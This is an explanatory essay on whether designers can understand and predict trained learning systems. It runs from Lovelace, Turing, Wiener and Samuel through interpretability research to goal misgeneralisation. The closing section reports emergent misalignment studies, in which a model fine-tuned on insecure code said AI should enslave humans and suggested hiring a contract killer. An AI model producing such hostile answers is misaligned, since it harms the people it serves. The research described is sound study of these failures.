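# Can designers understand and predict learning systems whose behaviour they did not specify?

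## What designers specify and what training decides

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from adjusting numbers to fit data or experience, and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. Most programs that recognise faces, recommend videos or hold conversations work this way. Engineers choose the system's structure, its training examples and the measure of success. A training procedure then sets the numbers, often billions of them, and nobody writes a rule for how the system will respond to a particular photograph or question.

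When a payroll program overpays someone, a programmer can usually look for the rule responsible, but an engineer who wants to know why a chatbot gave bad medical advice has only a very long list of numbers to examine. People were arguing about whether designers could understand and predict learning systems before anyone had built one of much practical use. The question was hard to settle partly because they meant different things by "understand", and people still do.

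### How training sets the numbers

A neural network, the kind of learning system behind nearly all current AI, performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes that stand for pieces of text, and multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights. It adds up the results and applies a simple operation, such as replacing every negative total with zero. Each later layer does the same to the numbers from the layer before, using its own weights, and the last layer's numbers are the output. Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless.

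Training needs an objective, which is a formula that scores how wrong the outputs are. Take the smallest possible network, with one weight w that multiplies the input, and one training example, in which an input of 2 should give 6. The objective is the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 4(2w − 6), or −16 at this point, so raising w slightly will lower the error. A procedure called gradient descent moves w a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring w ever closer to 3. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way, each according to its own slope. The designer supplied the example, the objective and the step size, but did not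 specify that the weight should be 3.

Training a language model has two broad stages. In pretraining, the network is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. After trillions of tokens, the network is good at continuing nearly any sort of text, helpful or not. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, which are scored by a person, by another network trained to predict people's preferences, or by a program that checks whether the code runs. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

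The idea of reinforcement goes back at least to the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), who described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* a machine built so that whatever happened shortly before a punishment signal would become less likely to happen again, and whatever led up to a reward would become more likely. He also noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. For example, a single score on a thousand-word answer can show that the answer was good, but not why.

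Designers write down the architecture, the training data, the objective and the training procedure, which together form the specification. Developers may also write documents about how they want a model to behave, but during training these documents can affect the weights only through examples and scores.

### Why the data leave behaviour open

Suppose the training data consist of three examples, in which 0 should give 0, 1 should give 1, and 2 should give 2. The obvious function x fits them, but so does x + x(x−1)(x−2), because the extra term is zero at all three points. At x = 3 the extra term is 6, so the first function gives 3 and the second gives 9. The functions also differ between the training points. At x = 1.5, they give 1.5 and 1.125.

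If the product is multiplied by any constant c, the function still fits the data perfectly, but its value at 3 becomes 3 + 6c, which can be any number. A fourth example at x = 3 would fix the value there, but including a further factor of (x−3) in the product leaves the value at 4 undetermined. The same step can be repeated after each new example, so no finite list of examples rules out every alternative.

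The rest of the specification determines which function training produces. If the designer allows only straight lines, x is the only candidate. If the designer allows any cubic curve, with four weights (a constant and the multipliers of x, x² and x³), infinitely many curves fit, and gradient descent ends at one of them. When all four weights start at zero and the objective is squared error, it ends at the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, where c = −1/7. The value of that fit at 3 is 15/7, or about 2.14, which is neither 3 nor 9. If the weight on x³ starts at 1 instead of 0, training again reaches a perfect fit, but its value at 3 is 18/7, or about 2.57.

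The designer in this example specified every ingredient but did not choose the behaviour at 3. That behaviour followed from the ingredients, and the designer would still have to work it out. For a cubic, this takes a few lines of algebra. Nobody has a comparable derivation for a network with billions of weights.

Despite what the example may suggest, trained networks are often right on new inputs, which is why people use them. But the training data alone doesn't guarantee that a network will do well on inputs outside it. Success also depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure, so a designer has to know something about how those work to be confident that the network will succeed again.

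### Four things that "understanding" can mean

It helps to pull apart four kinds of knowledge that a person might have about a trained network.

1. **The arithmetic.** Which multiplications and additions the network performs. Anyone who holds the weights always has this, completely.
2. **The algorithm.** Which method those sums carry out, described well enough that one could say what changing a part would do. A network that adds two numbers might carry digits as a schoolchild does, or might do something quite different, and the raw weights don't show which at a glance.
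3. **The output on an input one can run.** Feed the input in and look. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so a single run gives a sample of what the model might write, but one can run it again.
4. **Behaviour on inputs nobody has run.** This is prediction proper, and it is what a designer needs before releasing a system to people who will type things no tester thought of.

For a small enough machine, the four are the same. Turing described a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, with a lamp that lights in one of its three positions. A table with six entries (three positions, lever on or off) gives the next position in every case, and a second short table gives the lamp. Together, the two tables describe the machine completely. A digital computer is the same sort of machine in principle, and Turing pointed out that it is far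 easier to predict than the physical universe, where displacing one electron could decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. In a machine that moves between distinct states, small errors don't grow like that. But he estimated that the computer then working at Manchester had about 2 to the power 165,000 states, too many for anyone to write out the table, so the obstacle to prediction here is the amount of labour.

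People often confuse these kinds of knowledge. "It's only matrix multiplication" is true of the arithmetic, but those who say it often treat it as knowledge of the algorithm. "Nobody understands these systems" is mostly a complaint about the algorithm, but a listener may well take it to mean that nobody has any of the four kinds of knowledge.

### The dispute from Lovelace to Samuel

The earliest text in the argument is Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843), the long notes she added to her translation of an account of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that was never finished. In the last note, she denied that the engine could originate anything and wrote, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Her stated purpose, in the text reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), was to guard against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. In the longer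 extract in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine*, she also expected the engine to influence science indirectly, because rearranging formulae to suit it would show their relations in a new light.

Later writers usually give Lovelace a stronger sentence, that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order. Turing discussed that version and noted in a footnote that the word "only" isn't hers. Her own wording means that a machine can do whatever we can spell out, which is still true of computers. Adding "only" means that it can't do anything else, which learning systems seem to contradict. The stronger reading has some basis, because her remark about originating nothing points the same way. On either reading, she was talking about the algorithm. A person had to have the method already to order a calculation from Babbage's engine.

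One of Turing's two replies to Lovelace was that machines constantly surprised him, largely because he didn't do enough calculation to know what to expect, or did it in a hurry. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Without that assumption, someone can know every rule in a program and still not know what it will print. This reply only partly answers Lovelace, because a critic can say that Turing caused his own surprise by not working out the result beforehand. Turing himself expected critics to say that his surprise reflected no credit on the machine.

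Turing's other reply was about learning. He wanted machines that learn for a practical reason. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need about a thousand million binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might just write it by hand, if they discarded none of their work. He thought it better to write a simple "child" program and teach it. The teacher of such a machine, he wrote, would often "be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still to some extent predict what the pupil would do. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment.

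Turing accepted that designers would not know the algorithm, but thought they could still predict "to some extent" how the machine would behave on new inputs. The two are compatible, since schoolteachers can predict what their pupils will do without knowing how their brains work. He gave no measure of "to some extent", and his evidence was thin. He had taught one child machine a few things, by a method he called too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also explained how a machine that follows fixed rules can change its rules, which still confuses people. The rules that change are more modest and hold only temporarily, and he offered the United States Constitution as a parallel. In a neural network, the arithmetic and the training procedure stay fixed while the weights change.

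The same paper also gives a much less encouraging example about prediction. Turing had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, well under one per cent of the machine's capacity. When given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to any number not yet tried, and he allowed a thousand years for the attempt. At one reply every two seconds, an observer would by then have seen replies to about 16 billion of some ten thousand trillion possible inputs, or fewer than two in every million.

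Turing was answering the claim that people can't be machines because nobody can find the complete laws of their behaviour. If observation can't uncover the laws of a tiny program, then failing to find them in people doesn't prove that people aren't machines. The case also bears on learning systems, because it separates knowing how a program works from seeing only its outputs. Turing wrote the program and knew its arithmetic and algorithm, so he could have predicted any reply given patience. The observer could not use the replies already seen to predict the program's replies to other inputs.

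Turing's example may not carry over to neural networks. He offered it as a challenge, and the paper doesn't report that anyone took it up. He also didn't say what the program computed, and if it scrambled its input, it would be about the hardest kind of program to predict from the outside. A network trained to be useful ought to behave more regularly. The program shows that no amount of observation guarantees prediction, but not that observation generally fails.

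Ten years later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised the problem of time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) conceded that people may be able to comprehend, "sooner or later", the behaviour of any machine they build. But he worried that they might not comprehend it before the machine had finished its task, or even within any given number of years or generations. Criticism of what the machine did might then be correct but too late to help anyone.

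His example was IBM's checkers program, which could beat the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that such programming takes from the designer's mind "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions. The claim is that designers may not understand the algorithm in time for that understanding to be useful. He also argued that being able to intervene does not make up for this. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles but be unable to stand, because they get no signal about their body's position. Similarly, someone may have a working off switch but not know when to press it.

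Designers can run a machine beforehand on recorded or invented inputs and take as long as they like to study the results. This removes Wiener's deadline for those inputs, but not for the ones nobody thought to run, and Wiener described a case where nearly all the inputs would be of the second kind. A learning machine that controlled weapons in a push-button war could not train on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. It would have to train on war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

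Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program that could beat him, published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes his claim that "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". In the condensed text in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from those by rules the programmer also specified. The machine can't go further until someone has instructed it how to proceed. Samuel concluded that anyone who denies this must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

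Samuel's argument is better than its tone suggests. It directly challenges Wiener's habit of talking about slaves, genies and a machine's "tactical intentions". Its causal claim also holds for a modern neural network: the starting weights, the data, the objective and the update rule, with any random numbers the procedure draws, determine the final weights, and nothing else does. But a designer can put something in without knowing it. In the cubic example, the designer put in the value 15/7, in Samuel's sense, but may never have heard of it. His argument establishes that what was put in determines the arithmetic. For a program whose rules a person wrote, it also goes a good way towards establishing which algorithm runs, because the machine follows those rules. The rules written for a trained network describe how to train it, so somebody still has to discover the method that the finished weights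 carry out.

The dilemma at the end of his argument has less force. Turing would have readily accepted the second horn. He had compared the search for the "real" mind to peeling an onion, taking off one mechanical function after another, and wondered whether the last skin would have nothing in it, though he admitted that this was no proof. In any case, the dilemma is about whether a machine could have a will, and Wiener's war-game machine could do harm without one if its rule for victory were badly chosen and it had enough skill to follow that rule.

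Samuel never came to share Wiener's concern. In a 1962 abstract, *Artificial Intelligence*, he called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. Commenting on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) judged the later fears "largely unjustified" and accused those who held them of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Two decades of computing had by then been mostly harmless, but most of it ran on rules that people had written, so it is weak evidence about systems that learn their own. In the same comments he endorsed Wiener's statement from the early 1950s that the dangers of the machine are "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The war-game machine fits that description fairly well. Both men traced its purpose to the people who built it, which leaves Wiener's question of whether those people would find the mistake in time to act on it.

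## Understanding a system's principles or relying on what it has learned

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in is easier to believe of his own checkers program than of most later learning systems. He chose which features of the board the program considered, and the program learned how much weight to give each one. Later game programs relied more on learning. They also became much stronger, and their moves became harder to explain. Researchers still disagree about whether stronger play is worth the loss of understanding, and whether designers have to choose between the two.

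### From chosen features to learned ones

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was a sum of features, each multiplied by a coefficient. Suppose the score is 4 times the lead in pieces plus the lead in available moves (the numbers aren't Samuel's). A position one piece up but three moves down scores 4 − 3 = 1, which beats an even position at 0. If learning raises the coefficient for available moves from 1 to 2, the same position scores 4 − 6 = −2, and anyone who reads the two coefficients can see why the program now avoids it.

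Samuel supplied the rules of checkers and a list of features that he called redundant and incomplete. He left the program to find the features' signs and weights, except that he fixed the sign for the lead in pieces himself. Samuel noted that if that sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away. So he could say what changing a part would do, but he couldn't foresee the program's moves without scoring a great many positions. It needed only 8 or 10 hours of machine play to surpass him.

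He had also tried more abstract scoring methods that ignored the usual concepts of checkers, but none of them worked. He thought that randomly connected networks, trained by reward and punishment, should eventually lead to general-purpose learning machines, but practical ones were a long way off. His own approach worked at the time, but it required new programming for every new task. He also wanted a game that many people knew, so they could understand what the program was doing.

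Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied even more on human knowledge. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu (2002), wrote in *Deep Blue* that its evaluation had about 8,000 features, and that they had created and tuned most of it by hand. An engineer could look up what any one feature meant, but nobody can keep 8,000 in mind at once. Building a system by hand therefore doesn't guarantee that a person can follow it as a whole.

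AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, kept the search but replaced the hand-built evaluation with a neural network. It started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and beat the strongest conventional chess programs. Nobody chose the features its network uses, so there is no list of them to consult. However, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be calculated from the numbers inside the trained network, although it was not trained on any human games.

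A system that relies on what it has learned can perform worse when conditions change. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network of 270 million weights to play chess without any search, and it reached a rating of 2750, which is grandmaster strength. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), it drops closer to amateur level at Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The pieces move as before, and a lead in material is still worth having. A designer with a list of hand-written features could check which ones depend on the usual starting position. The network's designers have no such list, so the practical way to find out how well it copes with the change is to test it on the new game.

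### Whether a machine can teach what it has learned

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, thought good performance was too low a standard for a learning machine. In 1988 he proposed three criteria, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules or a formula. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, people must also come to understand those rules and perform better than people who have studied only the training data.

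Samuel's program arguably met the strong criterion, since anyone could print its coefficients. *Learning to Play* (2026) places AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, at the weak level, along with most modern machine learning.

The ultra-strong criterion is useful because it is testable. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) gives a definition from Muggleton and colleagues, in which a program's comprehensibility to a group of people is their average accuracy when they use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly and putting it away. Suppose people who studied a learned rule get 85% of new cases right, and people who studied only the examples get 70%. The first group has then learned something from the rule. If both groups get 70%, it hasn't, however clear the rule looked.

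Some readable rules fail this test. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Lun Ai and colleagues (2020) gave people machine-learned theories of simple two-player games. Compared with people who learned by themselves, those given a theory did significantly better when it fell within a "cognitive window", roughly the range in which a person can understand and use an explanation, and significantly worse when it fell outside. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that even fluent English explanations written by language models did not yet suffice to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about.

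In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero without producing any rules. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's activations, the values its units take while it processes a position. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with one it had rejected. They looked for a vector v such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every depth, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at that depth in the preferred and rejected lines. Many vectors satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which tends to leave most entries at zero.

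Most directions found this way would be useless or already familiar to chess players, so the researchers filtered them. A concept passed the first filter if example positions helped another AI agent play similar positions better. The second filter kept concepts that carried information specific to AlphaZero's games. The researchers had used 17,184 positions to compare the network's activations on AlphaZero's games with those on grandmasters' games. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions, which suggested that those layers might hold something human play lacked.

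Four grandmasters, all former or current world champions, then solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and tried further puzzles. In one published example, most players would capture with a rook and press the attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, a slow plan that is the only way to keep the advantage.

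All four players found more of AlphaZero's moves after the teaching than before. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and small. They describe no comparison group of grandmasters who practised for as long without seeing the solutions, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Still, the result suggests that strong players can learn to anticipate an opaque system in positions that are new to them. The players learned from examples, as AlphaZero had, and the researchers found it hard to describe the concepts in words without oversimplifying them. The players may have become better at predicting AlphaZero without being able to explain how it works.

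### Do accurate models have to be opaque?

Statisticians had the same disagreement well before large neural networks were common. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) divided his profession into two cultures. Statisticians in the first assume that a fairly simple formula produced the data, estimate its coefficients and draw conclusions from them. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on data held back for checking. Breiman sided with the second. He objected mainly that the first culture's conclusions describe the formula, so if the formula is a poor copy of the real process, they may be wrong even when the model is easy to understand.

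Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made a broader case from history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, made some quick progress and then lost to search and learning methods that simply used more computation. Deep Blue fits this pattern because of its enormous search, although its evaluation was hand-built. Speech recognition, computer vision and Go followed a similar course. The record since 2019 has mostly supported him. But his evidence concerns how well systems perform, so an engineer can't use it to predict whether the winning system will fail on an unusual input, or to find the fault if it does.

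The best-known argument on the other side is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She objects to the common practice of keeping an opaque model and attaching a simpler one to explain it. If the simpler model matched the opaque one on every input, nobody would need the opaque one. Otherwise, the explanation is sometimes wrong about what the opaque model does, and a judge or doctor can't tell when.

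Rudin also argues that people don't usually have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. She reports that simple and complex methods often differ little in accuracy when the data are well prepared and come as a table with meaningful columns. Her main example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. A few if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted this about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score with secret workings that is used in American courts.

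She expects this to happen often because of what Breiman had called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. The effect concerns the set of all models of some type whose error is within a small margin of the lowest error any of them achieves. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 31% of the time. Such sets can be very large. Breiman pointed out that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty, and that many of the resulting formulas may fit almost equally well.

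Breiman took this as a reason to distrust anyone who infers the truth from a single formula. Rudin is more hopeful, concluding that a large set of models that fit the data probably contains one that people can understand. The cubic curves in the previous section are a small example, since one of the many that fitted the data was the straight line x.

However, a large set of models may not contain a readable one, and the way to show that it does is to find one. This is often practical when the data is in a table. People already know what the columns mean, so they can understand a short rule about them, and for small problems a computer can search the possible rules. Outcomes such as rearrest also depend on many things that no column records, so all methods run into roughly the same limit on accuracy, and a simple rule may reach it.

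Photographs and text are harder because a pixel means very little by itself, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A readable rule needs properties such as "has a curved beak" or "is being sarcastic", and in practice a network has to learn how to detect them. Rudin's paper includes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples and are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. A person can follow the comparison, but a conventional deep network still computes the features being compared. For language, nobody has produced a fully readable model that comes near the accuracy of a large neural network. Such a model may be possible, but without an example, Rudin's claim lacks support for language.

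### The price of a more readable language model

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to measure how much capability a language model loses when its designers make it easier to understand. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. This leaves each unit with only a few connections to trace. In an ordinary, or "dense", network, nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so tracing any one influence means following connections to almost every other unit.

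The researchers trained the models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They also limited activity so that about a quarter of the units had nonzero values at a time.

To measure how readable the results were, they wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model must decide whether a string of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the average penalty at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the right answer. They removed a unit by fixing it at its average value, so that it no longer responded to the input. The remaining part is a circuit,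 and they measured its size by counting its connections. When sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, the circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has opened, another registers which kind it was, and a later part of the network copies that information to the place where the string ends. Another circuit, which closes lists, measures how deeply the brackets are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If two brackets each contribute a signal of 1, the average is 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers predicted from this that the model would fail on very long nested lists, and it did, even with no parts removed. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

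Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. But the researchers could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as an obstacle. The researchers think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that he accepts the drawback of having to train special models because their circuits are so clean.

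One partial way around this drawback is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple translators between their activations. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's record of which type of quotation mark had been opened. When they translated this change into the dense model, it became much more likely to write the other type. They tried this on two small tasks and call the results preliminary.

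A small circuit may also be misleading evidence of what a model has learned. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on short English sentences and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then set a nonsense task in which the "right" next word was "is" if the sentence opening named a man and "when" if it named a woman. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 units. So the method can assemble a circuit for something the model presumably never learned to do.

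Another of Drori's tests used sentences with two names, where the pronoun at the end should match the first. In the sentences used to find the circuits, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. They had followed the second rule, which the full model did not rely on. Drori removed units by setting them to zero, a harsher method than fixing them at their average, and this may have made the problem worse. Drori concludes that the method of finding circuits is at fault and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

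*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. This suggests that sparse training does make models more readable, but the figure of 16 measures only the size of circuits, so it doesn't show how much better anyone understands the model.

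### The comparison with engineering

People who are comfortable with opaque systems often point out that engineers and doctors have long used things they couldn't explain. Steam engines pumped water out of mines more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't show how it reduces inflammation until 1971. If society had waited for explanations, it would have gone without both for decades.

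Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, claims the opposite, that engineers have always understood the devices they make. He means that they have an "input-output theory", a reasonably simple account that predicts what a device will do, which they then check by testing. The builders of steam engines had rules of that kind, because they knew from measurement how an engine's power varied with its size and pressure. They could not have explained heat correctly, so the history of steam would count against Worden if understanding meant knowing the underlying science. The historical examples show that people can do without a deep explanation, but they are much weaker evidence that people can do without a way to predict.

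Physical devices are also easier to predict. A beam that holds ten tonnes will normally hold five, so a builder can leave a margin by testing it well above the intended load. No one knows of a similar measure for language models, where passing a hard test would guarantee success on everything easier. Aspirin is a closer comparison, because doctors relied on experience of its effects. But the drug stayed the same, and later patients had much the same bodies as earlier ones. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and people keep finding new uses for models, so past experience may not apply.

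In another respect, AI is easier to study than the comparison suggests. Nineteenth-century chemists could not watch aspirin act on a cell, but researchers with access to a network can inspect every weight, run the network on the same input as often as they like, and change one part to see what happens.

Worden believes that none of this will help, because the only possible theory of a large network is a list of its billions of weights. He compares it to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, we know that it works for those 120 cases, but the next answer may be wrong. The comparison is fair if the table has no pattern. But a network trained on examples of multiplication may have learned a method that can be described much more briefly than its weights. The list-closing circuit is a small example, since researchers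 used a short account of it to correctly predict failures on inputs they had not yet tried. Worden's claim that such theories are impossible is therefore too strong. This example doesn't show that short accounts exist for most of what a large model does, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

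## How training produces behaviour that nobody specified

Developers usually judge a trained network by its score on test examples kept out of the training data. These examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so two networks can agree on nearly all of them and still behave differently on examples from other sources, just as different curves can pass through the same three points. People nevertheless tend to treat networks with the same score as interchangeable.

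*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. One of its examples is an epidemic. Suppose that 100 people have a disease (the numbers are illustrative). If each of them infects 0.5 others a day and a quarter of them recover each day, 125 people will have it tomorrow. If each infects 0.75 others a day and half of them recover, there will again be 125. Early case counts would therefore fit both descriptions equally well. But over the whole illness, a person infects an average of two others in the first case and 1.5 in the second. In the standard mathematical model of epidemics, the disease eventually reaches about 80% of the population in the first case and about 58% in the second.

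The same paper describes 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. On the standard test they scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. Their scores varied much more on stress tests, which use pictures made to differ from the training photographs. Choosing a classifier by its standard score would therefore in effect mean choosing its behaviour on those pictures at random. A developer can add a stress test and keep the classifiers that pass it, but can only test for differences that somebody has thought of.

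### An agent that learned to go right

In the same way, training can fail to determine which goal a system appears to pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was for reaching the coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the trained networks generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

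The reward was correct throughout, but going right and going to the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so neither had an advantage in reward. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but gets a low reward because it acts as if pursuing something else. They distinguish this from a capability failure, where the player dies or gets stuck.

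Langosco and colleagues use the word "goal" in a narrow sense. A player has a goal if its path is more likely to have come from some agent pursuing a reward than from a policy that pursues nothing in particular. They calculated these probabilities only for a small grid world. For CoinRun, they hypothesised that the player's goal was to move right, and ran further experiments to rule out the alternative that it was heading for the wall beside the coin.

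The success rate alone can also be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a player running to the right will often hit a coin by accident. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much better at going to the coin when it was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Both fixes require designers to know that the coin's position causes the problem.

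Sometimes it isn't clear what the right behaviour would be. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This would be a failure if the designer had meant "line" but not if the designer had meant "yellow", and the specification would have been the same in either case.

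### Emergent misalignment

These examples involve small networks and narrow tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley of the research group Truthful AI and colleagues reported a stranger case in large language models, in work that *Nature* later published. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller, more specialised set of data, in this case 6,000 synthetic programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, the original model hardly ever wrote insecure code, and the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time.

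That much was predictable. The researchers then asked questions unrelated to programming, and the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, against 0% for the original. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and when a user said she was fed up with her husband, it suggested hiring a contract killer. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. The rate varied widely between models. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* gives 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. In Qwen-Coder-32B, the worst affected of the study's downloadable models, it was only 6%, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*.

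*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two control experiments that narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become hostile, so training on code was not enough to cause the change. Models also did not become hostile when their training data presented the insecure code as educational, for instance because the user had asked for it to teach a class, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole explanation. The harmful effect appeared when the user in the training examples asked for ordinary help and the answer included a security hole without mentioning it.

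Before publishing, the researchers asked experts to predict what such an experiment would show. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that this survey was pre-registered and that the experts failed to predict the result. The survey is better evidence that the result was surprising than the usual claims of surprise, which people make after they know the answer. However, the experts had no earlier case of this kind to go on and would presumably do better now.

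Later work also found the effect in models trained on data other than insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Each model answered 168 unrelated prompts eight times, giving misaligned answers in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of cases respectively. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found the effect during reinforcement learning and in models that had received no safety training.

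A model can change broadly even when a narrow change would fit the data. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is measurably more stable and efficient, so training may favour that solution, much as it favoured small weights for the cubic curve. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong case in which the model fitted the narrow data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

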